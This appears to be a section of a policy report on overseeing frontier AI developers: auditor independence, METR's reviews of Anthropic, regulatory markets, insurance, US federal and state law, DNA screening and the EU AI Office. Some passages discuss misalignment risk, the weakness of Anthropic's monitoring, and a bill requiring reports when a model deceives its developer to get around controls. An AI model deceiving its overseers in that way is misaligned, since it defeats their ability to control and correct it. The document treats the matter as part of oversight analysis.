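The White House accord borrows the committee of directors from accounting but has no equivalent of the oversight board. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks.

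Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments. A-LIGN, another firm that audits technology companies, raised a similar objection. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would probably gain from rules that favoured established auditors. But undercutting is a real problem, and Gujarat's 24,000-rupee audits show where it can lead.

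People who do not sell audits have also criticised the accord. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, complains that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Even with a strict definition, qualified auditors would not immediately be available. Bramwell (2026) notes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that an Illinois law requires audits from a profession that does not yet exist. Accounting firms know how to check records and controls, but most do not know how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Many specialist evaluators can run those tests but do not know how to check records and controls.

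### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's work with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows what outside review could look like. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's case that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

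The three METR reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

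METR got much more access for its next assessment, which looked at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The two arrangements compare as follows:

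| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal data and systems, and about 15 staff interviews |
| Anthropic's control over the text | Could veto publication or remove any part | Could remove non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
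| Main finding | Risk probably low, but poorly demonstrated | Models probably improving about twice as fast as before |

The extra access revealed things that outsiders could hardly have worked out from the public report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", but conceded in the private version that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied the November assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

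The public can't check most of the evidence METR reviewed. Anthropic told METR that it had removed evidence that could help other developers move faster, which is a fair reason to keep it from competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. That is better than removing evidence without telling readers, but the public still has to take METR's word for what the missing evidence shows.

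Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reasonably specifies that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consultancy. Accenture has a clearer commercial conflict because it sells services built on Anthropic's models.

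Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

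The claim about access is the most serious, because METR has something to lose from a harsh report even though it charges no fee. The claims about money and friendship are suggestive, but METR's findings count against the idea that it approves whatever Anthropic writes. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic, but it has not yet had to conclude that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model.

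METR's autumn reviews also didn't cover the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had disclosed a serious lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are easier to identify than members of the public, so the gap was probably less dangerous than a similar one in the public product. But an auditor who read only Anthropic's policies could not have found it. That would have required records of which conversations the filters had checked.

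### Auditing a company against its own threshold

An auditor can determine whether a company followed its own safety rule, but compliance doesn't show that the rule is strict enough. Suppose one developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus, and another promises them only for a model that multiplies the chance by at least ten. Each then develops a model that multiplies it by five. The first company adds the safeguards and the second releases its model without them. An honest auditor would pass both companies because each followed its own rule.

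The company can also change its thresholds between audits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that the company reworded its higher biological threshold and had updated its AI research threshold since the previous report. An auditor who checked the models only against the current wording would not notice if the company had loosened a threshold.

An auditor could instead assess the danger directly, as METR did when it judged the risk low. That is more useful, but someone still has to decide whether "low" is low enough, and an auditor has no more right than the company to decide that for the public. In Gujarat, the government had already made that decision by setting pollution limits.

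Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Biology is somewhat better off because evaluators can run uplift studies, though these are slow.

### Changing who chooses and pays

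Assigning auditors at random is the remedy with the best evidence. A public body could keep a list of qualified AI auditors and pick one at random for each developer, so that an auditor would no longer lose its client for writing a critical report. The main obstacle is the shortage of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. If only three organisations can test a frontier model's biological abilities, the public body would keep choosing among the same three and would struggle to drop one for poor work.

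Pooled fees would help with the same problem. Each developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, which would pay auditors a fixed rate. But whoever runs the fund becomes the auditors' real client. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and chose who got the work. If the AI developers' planned standards authority ran the fund, auditors would still need to please the industry, though no longer any one company.

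### Access, publication and accreditation

A right of access would let auditors see internal models, test results and records without relying on the company's goodwill. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to this in practice, but a right that the company can withdraw gives an auditor little protection. A fixed-term contract would give auditors more protection, though less than a law would. Auditors also need records to examine. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late if companies don't keep records as events happen.

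Close access might also weaken an auditor's judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results suggest that good incentives can overcome much of this bias, but those results may not apply to METR, whose staff worked alongside Anthropic's for weeks, while Gujarat's auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

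Publishing an audit report makes leniency riskier for the auditor, because other experts can criticise a weak report. Publication is less effective when the company can remove the main evidence, though a government body could still read the full version, as federal inspectors do with the nuclear industry's confidential reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which the companies had no power to approve the public text, although METR cautioned that it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability.

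Accreditation is an outside body's confirmation that an auditor is competent and impartial. Desai recommends it where appropriate, along with disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the auditor's work. Accreditation would keep out the worst firms, but an accreditor can check only whether auditors use accepted methods, and AI safety has few of those. Premature accreditation could reward firms that are good at paperwork and shut out specialists who might find something new. The developers' planned authority would reportedly set auditors' qualifications, which would let developers decide who is fit to audit them.

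### Licensed private regulators

Under a proposal called regulatory markets, the government would set the safety results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking models. This is meant to combine public goals with private expertise and speed.

AI companies might choose the most lenient regulator. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to model how a government could prevent this. In the model, a private regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies see what it has done before deciding whether to be careful. Good tests cost money and the government can't observe their quality directly, so a flat payment gives the regulator no reason to invest.

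Paying a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches can be self-defeating. If the regulator's tests are good enough to make every company behave safely, the regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. It then stops investing in its tests, and the companies become careless again.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose good tests cost $1 million and the government pays $2 million. A regulator that invests in the tests keeps $1 million, while one that doesn't keeps $2 million unless the government discovers that it missed unsafe behaviour. Investing is therefore more profitable only if the chance of discovery is more than half.

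The scheme's main weakness is that the government needs enough skill to catch failures that specialist firms missed, which is the same skill it hoped to get from those firms. The model also has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than the real market for frontier models is likely to have.

Independent verification organisations, a closely related idea, are private bodies that a state would license to certify AI models. Certification would usually be voluntary and would give developers some protection in court. An early version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits.

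This legal protection would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but an equally strong reason to look for the easiest certifier. If a lenient certifier approved a dangerous model, the public would be exposed to it and victims would find it harder to sue. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. A state could reduce this risk by revoking licences readily and weakening the legal protection, though developers would then have less reason to take part.

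### An insurer the companies own

A mutual insurer belongs to the companies it insures, so each member helps pay for the others' accidents. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI developers. It would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research. Dattani co-founded a company that certifies and insures AI products, and so has a commercial interest in insurance as a solution.

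Using insurers as inspectors is attractive because they would lose money by being lenient. Nuclear companies' joint insurance seems to have worked partly for this reason. But an insurer's incentive is to prevent the losses it expects to pay for, which could be a tiny part of the harm from a biological attack.

NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) explains why. An outbreak can spread across borders and keep causing harm long after the original mistake, and some losses may have no clear cause. One company might have supplied the AI model, another the DNA and a third the laboratory, which makes it hard to decide who should pay.

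Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack causes $1 trillion of damage, the insurer could pay at most $20 billion, and there is a 10 percent chance a court would hold one of its members responsible. The insurer's average loss from such an attack is $2 billion, or 0.2 percent of the damage. It would have good reason to prevent ordinary accidents such as data breaches, but far too little reason to spend money preventing a pandemic.

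A government could strengthen that incentive by making developers liable under clear rules and requiring them to hold much more insurance. It could also require the insurer to include people from outside the industry in setting its safety conditions, because the members would own the insurer that inspects them and could vote for a looser standard if they all wanted one.

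## Is government oversight of these bodies adequate?

Auditors, licensed private regulators and mutual insurers all work better when a government can overrule them. To do so, the government needs the legal power to reject or change a standard, because otherwise officials can only advise. It also needs access to the evidence, including test results that a company would prefer to keep private, and staff who can judge it. Finally, it needs sanctions large enough to affect a company's decisions.

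Having three of the four may not be enough. The US aviation regulator had ample legal power over Boeing but didn't know enough about the 737 MAX's software to use that power. The nuclear regulator came closer to having all four, since it could read the industry body's confidential reports and close a plant.

### The US testing centre

The United States has no regulator for frontier AI. The government's main technical experts work at the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Developers voluntarily let the centre test their models, but it can't stop a release or reject a company's safety framework.

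*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million, possibly because it counts money from other sources, and considers even that too small for the centre's job. If we assume for illustration that a skilled tester costs $400,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing power or laboratory trials.

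Officials agree that the centre needs more resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that it could benefit from extra resources (FedScoop, 2026). NIST, the centre's parent institute, planned in a budget presentation to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year (NIST, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The nuclear industry's own safety body had a budget of about that size in 2010.

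CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of NIST temporarily in charge (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

The White House has meanwhile taken closer control. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information, the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Critics told the Associated Press that this could lead officials to alter or play down findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and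 money.

The public now sees less of the centre's work. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent Kratsios and Cairncross a letter about a reported order to stop publishing frontier model test results. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, so the halt may have begun after that assessment or may apply mainly to American models. Officials can still act on unpublished results, but nobody outside the government can check whether they did.

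The centre's duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This gives it a reason not to publish findings that a foreign regulator could use to restrict an American model. The National Institutes of Health had a similar conflict of interest in the 1970s, when it both funded and policed genetic engineering.

The Commerce Department has one powerful sanction, export controls, which it imposed on two Anthropic models in June. But those controls didn't enforce any published standard.

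### The task force behind the accord

A separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord that six companies signed in September. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

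The window closes around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' minimum internal standards are due. That leaves little time to compare six standards, even if the companies hand them over promptly.

The task force has considerable political weight. Stan reports that the director of national intelligence, three vice-chairs and Kratsios attended the meeting that produced the deadlines. But none of the accord's four steps gives it the power to read an auditor's report, reject a company's standard or impose a penalty. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

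### Bills in Congress

On 29 September, the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a stronger scheme, a bill that would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and have safety plans in place. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

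Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so the Senate never voted and the bill's level of support is unknown. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

The concern about authority is partly justified because directors of the department's existing testing centre have not stayed long, and a board in the same department could face the same pressure. But Warner's bill would have given the government legal power and early access to models, both of which it lacks. The board would also have needed staff who could finish useful biology tests in 45 days.

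In the House, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan took a different approach in June, releasing a draft that would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also covered incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations, which are private certifiers that a government would license (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, its sweeping limits on state law would make it do more harm than good.

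Their later FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. According to a July summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), this official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for company frameworks and rules for licensing the certifiers. The official would also receive incident reports, including those of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

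This could give a federal official the power to find a company's framework too weak. How much that helps depends on the minimum requirements. If they only list the topics a framework must cover, a company could meet them with any threshold it liked. To limit risk, the official would have to specify a baseline for measuring uplift and the maximum acceptable uplift.

Obernolte also has a bill that would write the testing centre into law. A House committee advanced it on 25 June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Without such a law, an administration can more easily rename, redirect or close the centre.

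*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. That would make a binding standard more likely, though the president could veto it, and an override requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### What the states require

California and New York have the most relevant laws that are in force or about to take effect. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Their frameworks must explain how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

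The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also send that office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess developers and publish annual reports. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

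These laws make a company's promises legally binding, which no voluntary body can do, but the company still writes the promises. Under SB 53, it can weaken a threshold in its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A developer that fears a penalty can also write a vaguer framework that is harder to breach. The state can punish a company for misleading the public about its safeguards, but it can't set a stricter threshold under SB 53.

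The penalties are also small for the largest developers. In a hypothetical case where a model earns $100 million a week, a $1 million penalty would equal less than two hours of revenue. Several violations would cost more, and bad publicity might too, but the fine alone would hardly justify delaying a release.

States can also go to court. On 15 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and had misled the public. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) calls this development and testing "unsafe experiments". A lawsuit can uncover internal records that a company would not otherwise publish, but it comes after the fact and would be a poor substitute for stopping a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

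### Can Washington override the states?

The Trump administration has tried for a year to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

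None of these is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission, acting alone, can override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That seems right as a general rule, since an executive order can direct federal officials but can't repeal a state's law. A court could still find that a particular state law conflicts with a federal one.

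Pressure can affect state laws even without a court ruling, though. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on giving people notice, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were still undecided. EPIC said the rewrite removed many safety and testing requirements. Colorado may have had other reasons for the change.

The FRONTIER Act would settle part of the dispute by stopping states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California and New York laws. On 19 November, however, Trahan published a revised plan for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one.

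If federal law set only a minimum standard, a weak law would do less damage because California could still require more. But someone would have to decide which law is more protective, which isn't always obvious. For example, one state might require faster incident reports while Congress required stronger audits.

### DNA screening and the missing replacement

The US has overseen gene synthesis through conditions on research grants. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that would have required scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and customers. Suppliers were to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides at first, and of 50 by October 2026. They would publicly state that they complied, so the framework gave buyers little evidence that the screening worked.

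It also had the same gap as the 1976 genetic engineering guidelines, since a company or private buyer without federal money could ignore it. A supplier that refused to screen would lose some customers but could still sell to everyone else.

An executive order of 5 May 2025 directed the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days. It called for screening that officials could verify and stronger penalties, including a loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. In principle, these changes would have corrected the framework's worst weakness. But the deadline passed in August 2025 with no replacement, which left suppliers with little beyond voluntary rules.

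Several bills would replace these arrangements with legal requirements. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules and check compliance. Such a law could cover every supplier that sells in the United States, whoever the customer is. The European Commission proposed binding duties for sellers of dangerous synthetic sequences in its December 2025 Biotech Act.

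In June 2026 AI companies also called for mandatory DNA screening, though they resist some rules on their own products. One good reason to seek a binding law on another industry's products is that AI companies can't provide this protection themselves. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't stop someone from ordering part of a virus.

They also have a commercial reason. In the earlier invented example, a new model raises expected deaths from 200 a year to 600, and the developer's limit is 200 extra deaths. The model adds 400, so the developer can't release it without stronger safeguards. If a law on DNA suppliers stopped half of all attacks, the totals would fall to 100 and 300. The same model would then add 200 deaths and meet the limit, and DNA suppliers and their customers would have paid for the improvement.

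This doesn't make the proposal a case of capture. It would cut expected deaths from 600 to 300, and careful suppliers would no longer lose business to competitors that don't screen. The danger is that legislators might treat a DNA law as a reason not to regulate AI models. Screening also wouldn't stop an attacker who gets a pathogen without ordering DNA, and an AI model could help the attacker do that too.

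### How private text gains legal effect in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets general duties and leaves much of the detail to other documents, including harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Experts draft each standard, national standards bodies vote on it, and the Commission checks it. If the Commission accepts the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that the company complies with the parts of the law the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

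Companies on the drafting committee can't give a text legal effect by themselves, because the Commission can refuse to grant it, as it did when it ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable.

The standards in progress mainly cover high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. For frontier models, the main document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote it after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. The Commission and the member states' AI Board then approved it as adequate. Companies that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while those that don't must demonstrate compliance by other means.

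The Code still leaves important choices to developers. Each signatory writes its own framework, including the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report on each of its riskiest models. The Office can question those choices, but it has no published numerical limit on biological risk to compare them with.

The EU AI Office has far stronger legal powers than any US body. The European Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to change it or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

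Strong regulatory powers are less useful if the evidence from developers is hard to interpret. GovAI's October 2026 report, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, finds that current rules leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. Developers use different methods, baselines and formats, so the EU AI Office can't easily compare their results.

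Developers have also focused on testing the version they release to the public. GovAI points out that trusted-access programmes, which give selected users different access to a model, can change its biological risk but get less consistent attention. The Office knows little about how a company responds to worrying results, before or after release.

The report makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. It also recommends that developers report how well their safeguards hold up against biological misuse. Some of the changes would need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code, but either would be easier than amending the AI Act. The Office could also choose a common baseline.

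Staffing may be the harder problem. The Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but they worked on all of AI policy, and only some could assess a frontier model. The Office has to judge evidence from companies that employ thousands of people and can pay much higher salaries.

### How much power may a private body have?

A FINRA for AI would face a constitutional limit in the United States. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large majorities of coal producers and miners set working hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a new coal law, under which industry boards proposed prices but a public commission could approve, reject or change them. Under the resulting rule, known as the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may assist a government agency, but the agency must keep the final decision.

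FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a broker it accused of ignoring an earlier order. Alpine sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that FINRA couldn't expel the firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had a chance to review the decision. Expulsions normally take effect immediately, so Alpine could otherwise have gone out of business before any public official looked at the case.

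The ruling was preliminary and fairly narrow. It let FINRA continue its hearing and did not decide whether FINRA's whole structure was constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

Horse racing is a closer parallel for standard-setting. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority the job of writing national safety and anti-doping rules. An appeals court struck down the law in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could check whether the rules fitted the law but couldn't change policies it disagreed with. Congress quickly gave the commission the power to change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the revised law in 2023. In 2024 the first court accepted the new rule-making arrangement but objected to the authority's enforcement powers, and the Supreme Court later sent the dispute back to the lower courts.

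The AI developers' planned standards authority avoids this problem as long as it stays voluntary, because it uses no public power. Hassabis's proposal would eventually make passing its tests a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States. A public agency would then probably need the power to change the tests and to review any refusal before it shut a company out of the market.

The more power a private body has, the more closely a public agency must supervise it, and the more experts that agency needs. This is a problem for anyone who favours a private body because the government lacks expertise. Under securities law, the SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a proposed FINRA rule. If an AI body updated its tests every three months, as Hassabis suggests, it could propose two more versions before an agency with the same timetable ruled on the first. The agency could approve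 each version without studying it, but that would defeat the purpose of oversight and might invite a lawsuit.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, finds a serious argument for giving private experts substantial regulatory authority, because the government knows less than the developers and moves too slowly. But Frazier calls that argument incomplete, because audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed in known ways and its supporters may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

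A private body could still develop and run the tests, then give the results to an agency, which would decide whether to block a model. The government would need fewer experts than if it did everything itself, but probably far more than the Commerce Department's centre has now.

European law similarly limits delegation to private bodies. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that European authorities couldn't delegate wide discretion to the private bodies that managed payments for scrap metal. The Commission makes the final decision on harmonised standards, which is consistent with that principle.

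### When the government is the weaker party

Critics of government oversight can cite much of the record above, including the missed deadline for DNA screening and the turnover at the AI testing centre. Officials who want American companies to win a race with China may not welcome evidence that an American model is unsafe.

Industry can also capture governments in more familiar ways. If an agency approves a weak private standard, as the Interior Department did with the oil industry's, the public may trust the standard more than it deserves.

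Frazier argues, in a passage reproduced on Legal Theory Blog, that regulators may apply rules in an "ad hoc, arbitrary fashion". The June export controls are a good example, at least from the companies' perspective. Frazier also argues that other countries may accept an independent system of evaluation more readily than one run only by the US government. That is plausible, though foreign governments might be just as suspicious of a body run by three American developers.

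These are strong arguments against giving one politically controlled office complete discretion, but weaker arguments for having no public overseer. Companies also change their rules when it suits them, and voters can't replace a company's board. Congress could reduce political pressure by giving an agency's leaders fixed terms, funding it through fees on developers and requiring it to publish its reasons when it overrules its technical staff. The president may still be able to remove the leaders, depending on how courts interpret presidential power.

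Having several overseers also gives some protection if one is captured or fails to act. California can sue a developer when federal officials do nothing, and the EU can test a model that the US government has approved. However, companies would pay more to satisfy them all, and conflicting demands could slow useful work.

### How the regimes compare

The EU comes closest to meeting all four conditions, although its powers over frontier models are new and it has few staff to use them. In the United States, states impose the strongest legal duties, while most of the technical expertise in government is in a federal centre that cannot enforce standards.

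| Regime | Power to reject or change a standard | Access to evidence | Staff able to judge it | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord and task force | None | No stated right to company or auditor records | Could draw on other agencies | None in the accord |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | None | Voluntary access to models | Skilled but few, with no permanent director | None of its own, though the Commerce Department can restrict exports |
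| California and New York | Can require a framework, but the company chooses its thresholds | Published frameworks, incident reports and, in California, summaries of internal risk | Limited, with a new office in New York | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| US synthesis screening | None over private suppliers generally | Mostly suppliers' own statements | No dedicated inspectorate | Loss of federally funded customers under the 2024 framework, now in doubt |
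| EU Code and AI Office | Commission approves the Code and can require a developer to do more | Can demand documents and test models, but biology results are hard to compare | Growing, but small beside the developers | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, and withdrawal from the market |
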